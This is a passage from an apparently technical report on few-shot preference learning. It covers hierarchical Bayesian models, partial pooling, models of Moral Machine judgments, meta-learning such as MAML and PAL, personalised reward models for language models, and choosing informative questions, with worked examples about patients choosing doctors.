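A learner can also pick up an overhypothesis that is too specific. Bags that are all black or all white fit the belief that every bag is uniform in colour, but also the narrower belief that every bag is either all black or all white. Kemp and colleagues point out that a single green marble separates the two. A learner with the first belief predicts that the rest of the bag is green, while a learner with the second has no prediction. A similar case in the clinic might be a patient who picks a doctor for speaking Breton, when no earlier patient has asked for Breton. If the learner knows that people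 are consistent about language in general, it can predict that this patient will also want a Breton-speaking dentist, provided it recognises Breton as a language. The modeller supplies dimensions such as colour and language, because the model doesn't discover them itself.

### Why the general lesson can come first

A learner with a hierarchical model can sometimes generalise about individuals without first getting to know several of them well. Suppose we can draw 64 marbles, every bag is in fact uniform, and half the bags are black. We want to know whether $\alpha$ is 0.1 (bags are nearly uniform) or 1 (bags vary a good deal), and for simplicity we already know that $\beta = 0.5$. The evidence about $\alpha$ depends on how we spread the draws across bags.

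| How we draw 64 marbles | Odds in favour of α = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 1 from each of 64 bags | 1 to 1 |
| 2 from each of 32 bags | 2,200 to 1 |
| 4 from each of 16 bags | 3,900 to 1 |
| 8 from each of 8 bags | 650 to 1 |
| 32 from each of 2 bags | 17 to 1 |

The second marble from a bag matches the first with probability 0.95 if $\alpha = 0.1$ and 0.75 if $\alpha = 1$, so each matching pair multiplies the odds in favor of $\alpha = 0.1$ by 1.27. A single marble from a bag gives no such evidence because there is no second marble to compare it with. Drawing 32 marbles from each of two bags teaches us a lot about those bags, but nothing about any others. Kemp and colleagues ran the same comparison with both parameters unknown and measured the average value of $\alpha$ that the learner ended up with, and two marbles per bag worked best. If a value learner has a fixed number of questions for finding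 out whether people are consistent, it should ask many people a few questions each, with at least two per person.

Asking each person one question is enough to learn the average. *Hierarchical models*, a chapter of an online tutorial on probabilistic models of thought, describes a simulation in which every bag mixes red and blue marbles two to one and the learner sees one marble from each of up to 12 bags. The learner's estimate for bags in general improved faster than its estimate for the first bag, which also kept improving although no more marbles were drawn from that bag. The chapter calls this the blessing of abstraction. A model with more parameters usually needs more data, but here the extra level lets each bag's data inform the estimates for all the others. One marble per bag was sufficient because the simulation fixed the equivalent of $\alpha$ in advance.

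A learner can be nearly certain about the general level while remaining uncertain about every individual. Kemp and colleagues gave their model a pair from each of 32 bags. Of these pairs, 22 were mixed, five were all white and five were all black. The model became fairly certain about $\alpha$ and $\beta$ but not about the contents of any one bag. Kemp (2008) calls this abstract-to-concrete learning in his thesis, *The acquisition of inductive constraints*, and expects it when a learner has many sparse or noisy observations. A service with many users and a few clicks from each is in that position. But the first thing it learns may be that one choice is a poor guide to the next, as in the example with 22 mixed pairs.

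Young children can learn an overhypothesis from a few examples. In 2002 Linda Smith and colleagues taught 17-month-olds made-up names for four categories of object. The two objects in each category had the same shape but differed in colour, texture and size. After eight weeks the researchers showed the children an object with a new name and asked for another one. The children picked the object with the same shape 70% of the time, where guessing would give 33%, and 65% in a repeat of the experiment. Children of 19 months don't normally do this. Given data on the same eight objects, Kemp and colleagues' model also favoured shape for new categories.

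The model doesn't account for everything Smith's group found. Children who played with the same objects without hearing their names didn't extend the lesson to new categories. In the model, names make no difference if the learner can tell which objects belong together. The children may not have been able to tell, or names may matter in a way the model leaves out. Either way, the model's data must show which marbles came from which bag. Likewise, a value learner's data must show who made each choice, and that information may be missing when a family shares an account.

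### Do people learn what kind of rule to expect?

Moral rules are a test of whether adults form overhypotheses about what others want of them. As the last section explained, people tend to read a new rule as act-based, meaning that it forbids causing an outcome but not allowing it to happen. The size principle can explain this reading when people have seen several examples, but Nichols and colleagues found that people read the rule this way after only one. If half the violations of a broad rule would be failures to prevent something, a single forbidden act favours the narrow reading by only two to one. People must therefore have expected an act-based rule before they saw the example.

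Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, propose that this expectation is learned rather than innate. Most of the rules we meet are act-based, so we come to expect the next one to be too. They tested whether experience with some rules changes what people expect of another rule.

In the first of three studies, participants learned either three act-based rules or three consequence-based rules. Consequence-based rules also forbid allowing the outcome. Participants then saw evidence about a new rule, and those who had learned the consequence-based rules were more likely to think it prohibited allowing an outcome. In the second study, learning three consequence-based rules had a stronger effect than learning one. The third study used laws. Participants who read examples of strict liability, under which a person is responsible even for accidents, were more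 likely to think that an unrelated new rule also covered accidents.

People use evidence about earlier rules when they interpret a new one. This makes it plausible that they learned their usual expectation, but it doesn't prove it, because an innate bias that experience can adjust would give the same results. May notes that both sides give similar reasons why act-based rules are common. Nichols holds that such rules are easier to follow and enforce, and a nativist can answer that evolution favoured them because they helped large groups cooperate.

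It is also surprising that three rules were enough. Suppose an adult has met 200 rules in her life, 180 of them act-based. With a uniform prior over the proportion, she gives the next rule a probability of 181/202, or 0.90, of being act-based. After she sees three consequence-based rules in a laboratory, this becomes 181/205, or 0.88. A change that small would be very hard to detect. The participants probably treated the experiment's rules as a separate kind with its own pattern, much as we expect the rules of a new card game to resemble one another more than they resemble the law. A learner that works this way needs a way to decide which examples belong together.

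### Partial pooling

Many preference data are numbers rather than colours. For these the simplest hierarchical model gives an estimate known as partial pooling. Suppose each patient has a true wish for control on a ten-point scale, and these wishes vary around a group mean $m$ with variance $t^2$. A patient's ratings vary around her own true value with variance $s^2$, because of noise. If her $n$ ratings average $\bar{y}$, the best estimate of her true value is

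$$\hat{\mu} = w\,m + (1-w)\,\bar{y}, \qquad w = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + n\,t^2}$$

The formula sets $w$, the weight on the group mean, so that each estimate for this patient is weighted in inverse proportion to its expected squared error. That error is $s^2/n$ for her own average and $t^2$ for the group mean.

Suppose $s^2 = 4$, $t^2 = 1$, the group mean is 6, and one patient's ratings average 9. The last three columns give the expected squared error of three ways to estimate a patient's true value.

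| Ratings | Weight on the group | Estimate for her | Her ratings alone | Group mean alone | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 7.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.17 | 8.5 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.17 |

With two ratings per person, a learner that ignores individual differences has half the error of one that relies only on each person's own ratings. This may partly explain why the shared model did so well against personalised ones in the Chatbot Arena test described earlier. Partial pooling does better than both at every $n$, provided $s^2$, $t^2$ and $m$ are right.

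The marble formula is the same calculation. Its weight on the average mix $\beta$ is $\alpha/(\alpha + n)$, and dividing the top and bottom of $w$ by $t^2$ gives the same expression with $s^2/t^2$ in place of $\alpha$. So $\alpha$ is a ratio of noise within people to differences between them. In the patient example this ratio is 4, so four ratings put equal weight on the patient and the group.

The learner can estimate the spread between people from the data. Patients' averages vary because of real differences and leftover noise, so their variance is $t^2 + s^2/n$. If averages of two ratings have a variance of 3 and we know that $s^2 = 4$, noise accounts for 2 of the 3, leaving 1 for $t^2$. We estimate $s^2$ from how much each patient's own ratings differ, so we need at least two ratings from some of the patients. With one rating each, we would see only the total, $s^2 + t^2$, and could not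 separate its two parts. For the same reason, drawing one marble from each bag does not reveal $\alpha$.

The errors in the table are averages over the whole group. Pulling estimates towards the mean can make them worse for people far from it, a problem covered in a later section.

### Moral judgments about self-driving cars

*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) combines both meanings of "level" in one model, which describes choices by abstract features instead of single items and pools data across people. The data came from the Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors a self-driving car whose brakes have failed and asks whom it should spare. By October 2017 the site had collected more than 30 million answers. A typical session has 13 dilemmas, each with characters drawn from a set of 20, such as an old man, a female doctor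 or a dog. The characters may be passengers or pedestrians, and the pedestrians may be crossing on a red light.

The researchers first translated each outcome into 18 features that they had set by hand, including "young", "old", "female", "doctor" and "non-human". An old man counts towards "old" and "male", for example. Each respondent $i$ has a vector $w_i$ of 18 weights, which the paper calls moral principles. The value of an outcome is the weighted sum of its features, and the logistic formula from the first section turns the difference in value between swerving and staying into a probability. The hierarchical part is

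$$w_i \sim \text{Normal}(w^g, \Sigma^g)$$

where $w^g$ holds the average weights of the group and $\Sigma^g$ describes how its members differ. The diagonal entries of $\Sigma^g$ play the part of $t^2$, one for each feature. The other entries record which weights go together. If people who care a lot about infants also tend to care about pregnant women, a choice about an infant is evidence about both weights. Without these links, eight yes-or-no answers would be hopelessly few for estimating 18 weights.

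To test the model, Kim and colleagues collected the first 13 judgments of 10,000 respondents and drew samples of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 people from them. They fitted the model to each person's first eight judgments and predicted the remaining five. They used three simpler models as benchmarks.

| Model | What it weighs | Whose weights |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | Characters and circumstances, one by one | One set for everybody |
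| Benchmark 2 | 18 abstract features | One set for everybody |
| Benchmark 3 | 18 abstract features | A separate set for each person, with no link between people |
| Full model | 18 abstract features | A set for each person, tied to the group |

The full model and the first two benchmarks became more accurate as the number of respondents grew. Benchmark 3 did not, because nothing it learns about one person affects its predictions for another. More respondents could improve the full model's predictions for a given person only through what it learned about the group.

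Kim and colleagues treat the accuracy gap between the first two benchmarks as the gain from abstraction, the gap between Benchmark 2 and the full model as the gain from individual differences, and the gap between Benchmark 3 and the full model as the gain from the group. However, the full model also has links between weights, which every benchmark lacks, so some of its advantage in the last two comparisons could come from those links. The smallest samples also give noisy estimates. Four respondents provide only 20 judgments to predict, so at an accuracy of around 75% a single run has a standard error of nearly ten percentage points. With 128 respondents there are 640 judgments, and the standard error is under two points.

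Abstraction improves accuracy only when data is limited. Any set of weights on the 18 features corresponds to a set of weights on the individual characters and circumstances. The old man's weight, for instance, is the sum of the weights for "old", "male" and any other features he has. Benchmark 1 can therefore represent everything that Benchmark 2 can, and with unlimited data it would do at least as well. Abstraction helps here because it reduces the number of weights to learn from 24 to 18 and lets the learner apply evidence about one old character to another. If the features were badly chosen, the same restriction would reduce accuracy once there was enough data.

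### How much depends on the features

Kim and colleagues did not learn the features, and they assumed that all the respondents in a sample belonged to one group. Another analysis of Moral Machine data, *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), shows how much the choice of features matters. Agrawal and colleagues took about 12.5 million decisions between two groups of pedestrians, trained a series of models on 80% of them, and predicted the rest. Each model used a single set of weights for everybody.

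| What the model distinguishes | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Only the number of lives | 57.1% |
| People and animals | 63.0% |
| Each of the 20 characters | 73.2% |
| Characters, plus whether the car must swerve and who is crossing illegally | 76.3% |
| The same, plus six types of dilemma | 77.1% |
| A neural network, with no features chosen by hand | 77.4% |

The first two descriptions are too general, and with this much data they lose ten points or more as a result. Agrawal and colleagues found the six types of dilemma by looking for cases where the network predicted well and the fourth model didn't. In one, a pregnant woman is crossing illegally and a cat is crossing legally. People saved the woman 78% of the time. The network predicted 80%, but the fourth model predicted 41% because it heavily penalized breaking the law. People seem to notice that the choice is between a human and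 an animal, and then largely ignore the traffic lights. Weights on single characters can't represent that, so the researchers added a feature for it.

Finding features this way takes a lot of data. The neural network overtook the simpler models, which used hand-built features, only at around 100,000 decisions. A learner with eight judgments from each of 128 people has about 1,000, so it has to get its features from somewhere else.

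In *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, Sivill (2019) rebuilt Kim and colleagues' model using data from a German study, in which 201 people drove repeatedly through virtual towns and mountains and had to choose which lane to hit. The rebuilt model predicted 82% of their decisions. This supports the hierarchical part of the method but doesn't test abstraction, because Sivill used as many features as there were kinds of character (six).

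Sivill also doubts that a normal distribution suits moral weights. It assumes that most people are close to the group's average and that hardly anyone is far from it, which may be false in a society with deep moral disagreements. The assumption matters most when there are few data per person, because the prior then has the most influence on the estimate. Sivill is also concerned that visitors to the Moral Machine may treat it as a game. People who click at random would add noise, some of which a model can allow for. People who enjoy giving outrageous answers would be a bigger problem, because their answers are consistent and so harder to separate from real preferences.

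Response times might help to tell considered choices from careless ones. Among 1,727 American respondents, Kim and colleagues found that people answered faster when the model's prediction of their choice was more certain. Response times might also help to separate a mild preference from a strong one that a person follows unreliably, which choices alone can't do, as the first section explained. The paper reports only the correlation, but Kim's master's thesis from the same year, *A computational model of moral learning for autonomous vehicles*, includes response time as a third aid to learning from few judgments, beside abstraction and the relation between individuals and society.

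### Customers, demonstrators and groups

Marketing researchers have used such models since the 1990s. In a conjoint study, a company shows people descriptions of products that differ in price, brand and other attributes, and uses their ratings or choices to estimate how much weight each person gives each attribute. Without pooling, each person has to judge more products than there are attributes, so questionnaires are long and respondents get tired. In 1996 Peter Lenk, Wayne DeSarbo and colleagues showed that a hierarchical Bayesian model can recover the differences between people from shorter questionnaires, even when each person gives fewer answers than there are weights to estimate. Kim and colleagues also had fewer answers than weights, with eight judgments per person and 18 weights.

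Also in 1996, Peter Rossi, Robert McCulloch and Greg Allenby estimated what a little data about each customer is worth. They fitted a hierarchical model to households' shopping records and used it to decide which households should get which discount coupons. Targeting based on a single observed purchase raised the net gain in revenue by 50% compared with sending everyone the same coupon. Targeting based on a fairly short purchase history raised it to two and a half times the gain from the uniform coupon. These figures depend on the model being right, because they come from its estimates of how people would respond. Conjoint studies have a practical advantage over most preference data, because the researcher designs the products and can make sure that no two attributes always occur together.

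Inverse reinforcement learning applies the same approach to behaviour. It infers a person's goals, expressed as a reward function, from a sequence of actions instead of a choice between two options. In 2011 Christos Dimitrakakis and Constantin Rothkopf extended it to many demonstrations, under the name Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning. The demonstrations may come from several people doing the same task or from one person doing different tasks. Each demonstration has its own reward function, and all the reward functions share a prior that expresses how closely related they are. A care robot could learn from the first kind of data what patients generally want at mealtimes, and from the second what one patient wants across the day. The method also has a prior on how close each demonstrator comes to acting optimally, so the learner can allow for actions that are clumsy rather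 than intended.

A learner that uses a shared prior must also work out who shares it. An extension of Kemp and colleagues' model learns these groups too. Each kind of category has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and the learner doesn't know in advance how many kinds there are or which categories belong to them. Before the learner considers a new category's features, the probability that the category joins an existing kind is proportional to the number of members that kind already has, with a small chance that it starts a new kind. With the paper's settings and four earlier categories split evenly between two kinds, the fifth joins each of them with probability 0.44 and starts a third with probability 0.11. The features then shift these probabilities. After two examples from each of two solid and two non-solid categories, the model had found both kinds and generalised by shape for solid things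 and by material for non-solid ones.

The same method, applied to patients, could find one group that wants control over every decision and another whose wishes depend on the decision. In 2012 Jaedeug Choi and Kee-Eung Kim used a prior of this type in inverse reinforcement learning, so that the data determine how many reward functions underlie a set of demonstrations. Like most such methods, theirs builds reward functions from features the designer supplies, so it can find that people fall into groups but not that they care about something missing from the list.

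## Can the general structure be learned by training on many related tasks?

The hierarchical models in the last section needed people to supply the features, such as "young" or "colour", and to choose the form of the prior. That is hard when the options are paragraphs of text or movements of a robot arm. Meta-learning replaces much of this work with training on many related tasks. The learner is trained on people or tasks for which it has plenty of data, each time predicting held-out choices after seeing only a few. Its parameters come to capture what these people have in common, and it starts from those parameters when learning the next person's preferences.

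### Training a starting point

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced the best-known method, MAML. It works with any model that learns by gradient descent, meaning that the model repeatedly adjusts its parameters in the direction that reduces its error. For patients, one round of training goes like this:

1. Pick a patient from the training data and split her choices into a small set of, say, five and a held-out set.
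2. Start from the shared parameters $\theta$ and take one or a few gradient steps on the small set.
3. Measure how well the adjusted parameters predict her held-out choices.
4. After doing this for several patients, change $\theta$ in the direction that would have reduced their held-out errors.

With a single step of size $\alpha$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \sum_i L_i^{\text{held-out}}\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla L_i^{\text{few}}(\theta)\big)$$

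where $L_i^{\text{few}}$ and $L_i^{\text{held-out}}$ are the errors on patient $i$'s two sets of choices. For a reward model, the error is usually minus the logarithm of the probability that the logistic formula gives to her choices. The starting point $\theta$ doesn't have to predict anybody well. It only has to be a place from which five choices lead to good predictions. When a new patient arrives, the learner carries out step 2 and stops.

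### In what sense the starting point is a prior

Suppose the learner estimates a single number for each patient, her wish for control on the ten-point scale from the last section. Its error is half the average squared distance between the estimate and her ratings, which average $\bar{y}$. The gradient at $\theta$ is then $\theta - \bar{y}$, and one step gives

$$\hat{\mu} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\,\bar{y}$$

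This is the partial-pooling formula, with weight $1-\alpha$ on the starting point $\theta$. If $\theta = 6$, $\alpha = 0.5$, and her four ratings average 9, the estimate is 7.5, the same as before.

Training can find both $\theta$ and $\alpha$. The held-out error is lowest on average when $\theta$ equals the group mean. If the learner may also adjust $\alpha$, the best value is $nt^2/(s^2+nt^2)$, which is the weight that partial pooling gives to a patient's own ratings. This works only because the learner measures its error on held-out ratings. If it used the ratings it had just adapted to, the best $\alpha$ would be 1, and it would not use the other patients' ratings at all.

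A second step of the same size would move the estimate to 8.25, which would be the right answer if the variance between patients were 3 instead of 1. So the size and number of steps reflect how much the learner expects people to differ. *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes* (Grant, Finn and colleagues, 2018) shows more generally that, for a linear model with squared error, a fixed number of gradient steps from $\theta$ leads to the most probable parameters under a normal prior centred on $\theta$. The spread of that prior depends on the step size, the number of steps and the data. MAML is then a form of empirical Bayes, in which the learner estimates the prior from many people's data.

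The match is less exact for neural networks and for the logistic formula. Gradient steps still keep the parameters near the starting point, but nobody can write down the prior this implies. MAML also produces a single estimate per person, whereas a full hierarchical model averages over all plausible parameter values. Grant and colleagues propose a correction that accounts for how precisely the data determine the estimate.

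A fixed step size can also give the data the wrong weight when the amount of data changes. In the example, a step of 0.5 gives 7.5 whether the patient has supplied four ratings or twenty, whereas partial pooling would give 8.5 after twenty.

The step size also matters when examples are confounded. In the last section's example, the hierarchical model started with weights of 1 on explaining and 0 on family medicine. Fitting our patient's choices meant raising the sum of the weights by 1.1, and the model added 1.0 of that to explaining. Gradient steps with the same step size for both weights split the 1.1 equally, because only the sum affects the error. The weights become 1.55 and 0.55, and the probability that she prefers a cardiologist who explains to a brisk family doctor is 0.73, compared with 0.87 under the hierarchical model. Learning a separate step size for each weight would fix this.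 A step size ten times as large for explaining as for family medicine reproduces the hierarchical answer, and a neural network can get a similar effect by rescaling its internal features.

### Teaching robots with comparisons

In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) applied MAML to simulated robot arms. A person, or a program standing in for one, picks the better of two short clips of the arm. The arm then learns by trial and error, using a reward model fitted to these choices. Each task, such as closing a window, takes the place of a person with particular preferences.

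The reward model was first trained on ten kinds of task, with 25 variations of each. It was then trained on six new tasks, using between 200 and 2,500 comparisons depending on the task. This was a twentieth of the number that earlier work had used for PEBBLE, a method that learns every task from scratch. The robot arms still succeeded nearly 100% of the time on almost all the tasks, while PEBBLE learned nothing useful from the same number of comparisons. However, only the new tasks needed fewer comparisons. The initial training took 6,000 for each of the 250 variations, or 1.5 million in total, and a program could supply them only because it had access to the true rewards.

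An expert user also trained the arms, giving 64 comparisons for closing a window and 100 for closing a door. PEBBLE couldn't close the window with this feedback, but it made some progress with the door, probably because an arm can close a door by slamming into it. The pretrained reward model favoured grasping the handle first. Hejna and Sadigh treat this as a case where pretraining restricted the reward model too much. In this report's terms, a general lesson about handling objects kept the arm from learning a simpler solution. They also expect learning from scratch to do better when a task is very unlike the practice tasks.

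*Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reduces the number of comparisons to ten. In its experiments, simulated animals had to learn, for instance, which direction to run in or how fast. During training, each task gets a short vector of numbers (a latent embedding), and the agent learns how to act for any such vector. For a new task, the learner draws a pool of candidate vectors and keeps the one that contradicts the fewest answers to the comparisons. It therefore only has to pick a goal from the family it trained on, which is much easier than learning a reward function.

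Ten binary answers can separate at most $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ candidates if every answer is reliable. If up to two may be wrong, each candidate is compatible with $1 + 10 + 45 = 56$ sequences of answers, so ten answers can reliably separate no more than 18 candidates. Ren and colleagues designed their questions to tolerate two errors, then made each simulated answer wrong with probability 0.2, which produces more than two errors in about a third of runs. Their method still did better than four alternatives, and it did better with human answers, of which 6.2% were wrong, than with simulated ones. All four alternatives had also been trained on related tasks, so the comparison measures how well a method uses that training, not how much the training helps compared with starting from scratch.

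### PAL: a few prototypes and a weight on each

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, also leave very little to learn about a new person. Their reward model has a shared part, which represents the options, and $K$ prototype preferences $p_1, \dots, p_K$. Each user has an ideal point $a$, a weighted average of the prototypes, and the model scores an option $x$ by how close it is to that point:

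$$a = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, p_k, \qquad r(x) = -\lVert f(x) - f(a) \rVert^2$$

The weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The function $f$ places options and ideal points in a space where distance reflects how similar people find them. The learner fits $f$ and the prototypes to everyone's data and then freezes them, so it only has to learn $K$ weights for a new user.

For example, one prototype patient's ideal level of control might be 3 out of 10 and the other's 8. If we ignore $f$, a new patient with weights of 0.3 on the first prototype and 0.7 on the second has an ideal of 6.5. She prefers a doctor who offers 7 to one who offers 5, because the squared distances from her ideal are 0.25 and 2.25. The logistic formula gives that choice a probability of 0.88. Her five choices have to determine only one number, because the two weights add up to 1. But the model can't represent a patient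 whose ideal is 10, because no weighted average of 3 and 8 reaches 10. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

The number of prototypes, $K$, controls how finely the model distinguishes people. With $K = 1$, the model treats everyone as having the same preferences. As $K$ grows, it can represent more differences between people but needs more data from each person. Chen and colleagues prove, for a simplified linear version, that the number of comparisons a new user must supply grows roughly in proportion to $K$, provided enough other users have already contributed. In the terms of the first section, $K$ sets how widely the learner pools people. Whether a prototype stands for a taste in doctors or for a value like autonomy depends instead on $f$ and the prototypes themselves, which are learned in training.

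On one test, PAL predicted 91.6% of new users' choices after seeing ten comparisons from each user, while a model shared by everyone predicted 55.4%. This test was easy for PAL because the choices came from a version of a Reddit data set in which one group always prefers longer summaries and the other always prefers shorter ones, and the researchers set $K = 2$. On Pick-a-Pic, which contains people's real choices between generated images, PAL beat the best existing model even with $K = 1$, which allows no differences between people. Chen and colleagues suggest that the annotators' strict instructions had removed most of the individual differences.

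### Personalised reward models for language models

In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) combine the two ideas. They model a user's reward as a weighted sum of a few shared reward functions, and use MAML to train both the functions and the starting weights. One gradient step then adapts the starting weights to a new user. They tested this on PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people said which of the language models' answers they preferred, and on 40 annotators' comparisons of Reddit summaries. Each new user supplied 50 comparisons on the Reddit data, but only about half of their six or so conversations on PRISM.

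Other researchers train a network to infer a latent vector directly from a user's comparisons. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) describes an influential version, variational preference learning (VPL). An encoder network converts past comparisons into a mean and a spread for the vector, and a second network uses the vector to score new answers. In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the second network relies less on the vector when the vector is uncertain, so predictions move towards those of a shared model. Partial pooling has the same effect when a person has few ratings.

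*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an explicit hierarchical model. Its encoder turns each comparison into an estimate with its own variance, then combines the estimates, giving more weight to those with lower variance. The model learns its prior from all users, as a mixture of normal distributions, one for each of several kinds of preference.

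In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead write each user's comparisons into part of the network's weights. Each comparison changes those weights slightly to favour answers like the chosen one over answers like the rejected one. Training adjusts the rest of the network so that the changed weights predict the user's other choices well, much as in MAML.

The table compares these methods with an unpersonalised reward model trained on the same data. It gives results for new users where the researchers report them separately, but Wang and colleagues don't.

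| Method | Data | Users | Shared model | Personalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | PRISM | Real | 64.2% | 64.9% |
| Cai and colleagues | Reddit summaries | Real | 68.2% | 69.5% |
| Lee and colleagues | PRISM | Real | 60.2% | 61.6% |
| Lee and colleagues | Reddit summaries | Real | 60.4% | 62.4% |
| Lee and colleagues | PersonalLLM | Simulated | 90.5% | 95.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | PersonalLLM | Simulated | 48.8% | 61.3% |
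| Wang and colleagues | UF-P-4 | Simulated | 58.4% | 64.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | UF-P-2 | Simulated | 49.9% | 75.4% |

Personalisation improves scores by at most two points with real people and by about 5 to 25 with simulated ones. Simulated users are easier for these methods because researchers build them from a few components. In PersonalLLM, for example, each user is a mixture of existing reward models, which is also how several of the methods represent users. The real people in these data sets may differ less from one another, or may differ in ways that a few noisy comparisons can't reveal. Absolute scores can't be compared between papers, since the shared model scored 90.5% on one version of PersonalLLM and 48.8% on another.

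One result with real people is better. Xu and colleagues gained nearly six points on Reddit summaries with the help of unlabelled answers. But extra information doesn't always help. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), adding a user profile lowered one shared reward model's accuracy on lifestyle questions from 71.2% to 68.6% but raised a larger model's from 57.5% to 60.3%.

PAL did much worse on real preferences than on the summary-length test. It scored 0.6 points above the shared model for new PRISM users in Lee and colleagues' experiments and 2.8 points below it in Cai and colleagues'.

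The learned prior seems to matter. When Cai and colleagues fitted each user's weights without a meta-learned starting point, accuracy on PRISM fell from slightly above the shared model's to 63.1%, which is below it. Partial pooling showed the same pattern with two ratings per person. When Lee and colleagues replaced their learned prior with a standard normal distribution, overall accuracy on PRISM dropped from 61.8% to 60.2%, almost exactly the shared model's score. Their model was also better calibrated than the shared model, with about a third of the average gap between predicted probabilities and how often the predictions came true.

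These data seem to support only a coarse description of how people differ. Cai and colleagues found that two shared reward functions worked slightly better than one, and that adding more made no noticeable difference. People may still differ in more than two ways, but a handful of conversations per person may be too little data to estimate the others.

### More flexible, but harder to read

The main advantage of meta-learning over an explicit hierarchical model is that nobody has to list the features in advance. Kim and colleagues' model of moral judgments could use only the features its designers listed, whereas a reward model built on a language model can use anything the language model represents about a text. Meta-learning can also be fast. Lee and colleagues' method takes 0.6 milliseconds to compute a new user's weights once the language model has processed the examples.

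The disadvantage is that we can no longer directly see what the learner has concluded. In the marble model, $\alpha$ describes how uniform the bags are, and a weight in Kim and colleagues' model has a name such as "doctor". MAML's starting point, however, may consist of every parameter in a neural network. Methods with a few weights per user are easier to inspect, but the weights apply to prototypes or reward functions that have no names.

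Lee and colleagues partly solved this by drawing a map of PRISM users around eight learned kinds of preference. One user with 19 examples has a small region on the map and another with three has a large one, which shows how uncertain the model's estimate is for each. The map doesn't show whether one of the eight kinds means "likes short answers" or "doesn't want to be talked down to", so the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, classify these users' choices to describe what they liked.

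A learner can also write its conclusions in words. SynthesizeMe reasons about a user's past choices, writes a description of the user, and gives it to a language model that judges new answers. People can read the description and see how general it is. But in Cai and colleagues' tests, even the fine-tuned version was only 0.3 points more accurate than the shared model for new PRISM users, well within the variation between runs.

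A reward model can be accurate without having learned to infer a user's preferences from examples. Wang and colleagues studied reward models that take a user's earlier comparisons as part of their input. In one case, including the comparisons raised accuracy on the training data from 48% to 97%. But when the researchers swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels, so that the comparisons described somebody with the opposite tastes, only 14% of the previously correct predictions changed. The models had probably picked up other clues, such as which questions a user had asked. With Wang and colleagues' own method, 78% of predictions changed. The ideal figure is probably below 100%, because some answers are better for almost anyone.

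This test can show that a model's predictions depend on a person's choices, but not which preference the model has inferred from them. A model that had learned "likes family doctors" and one that had learned "likes doctors who explain" would both reverse their predictions. Held-out comparisons from the same source may not distinguish them either (see the second section). A test would need a different kind of choice, such as one between a cardiologist who explains and a family doctor who doesn't.

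## What should a learner ask when several levels fit the data?

A learner that can ask questions doesn't have to guess between lessons that fit the data equally well. With one or two well-chosen comparisons, it could learn whether our patient likes family doctors or doctors who explain.

### The best next comparison

Suppose the assistant gives each of these two lessons a probability of 0.5. As in the first section, a doctor with the feature she likes scores 2 points more than one without it, and the other feature makes no difference. Before asking anything, the assistant can calculate how much it should expect to learn from each question.

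The calculation uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If she will pick the first option with probability $p$, the entropy of her answer in bits is

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which is 1 when $p = 0.5$ and 0 when the answer is certain. The expected information gain of a question is the entropy of her answer now, minus the average entropy that would remain if the assistant knew which lesson was true:

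$$\text{EIG} = H\!\left(\frac{p_F + p_E}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p_F) + H(p_E)}{2}$$

Here $p_F$ is the probability that she picks the first option if she likes family doctors, and $p_E$ is the probability that she picks it if she likes doctors who explain.

| The assistant offers | $p_F$ | $p_E$ | Expected gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A family doctor who explains, or a brisk specialist | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 |
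| Two brisk specialists | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| A family doctor who explains, or a brisk family doctor | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| A specialist who explains, or a brisk family doctor | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

Offering another family doctor who explains is useless because both lessons predict the same answer. The second question is useless for the same reason, even though her answer is as unpredictable as a coin toss. The third question changes only one feature, but it yields little information because one of the lessons makes no prediction. The lessons predict different answers to the last question. If she picks the specialist, the probability that she likes doctors who explain rises to 0.88, and a second such answer raises it to 0.98.

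However, the calculation covers only the lessons on the assistant's list. If she wants respect for her autonomy, she will probably also pick the specialist who explains. Suppose the list had included autonomy from the start, with all three lessons equally likely. After two such answers, "explains" and "autonomy" would each have a probability of about 0.5, and asking the same question again would yield only 0.02 bits. The assistant should switch to asking about the two cardiologists from the first section, one of whom explains more while the other lets her decide. That question yields 0.47 bits.

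A question about preferences that matter to the learner's task may be more useful than the most informative question overall. An assistant that only books cardiologists has no reason to ask about care homes, however uncertain it is about them. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) applies this idea to choosing which patlients' outcomes clinicians should compare. The method picks the comparison expected to give the most information about the treatment effect that the researchers want to estimate.

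Questions also differ in how much effort they take to answer. Ranking four doctors takes longer than naming a favourite, but it can yield up to 4.6 bits of information, because there are 24 possible orders, while naming a favourite yields at most 2. *Beyond Labels* (2026) therefore divides the expected information gain by the expected effort for the respondent, and *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) discounts the expected gain by the chance that the person won't answer.

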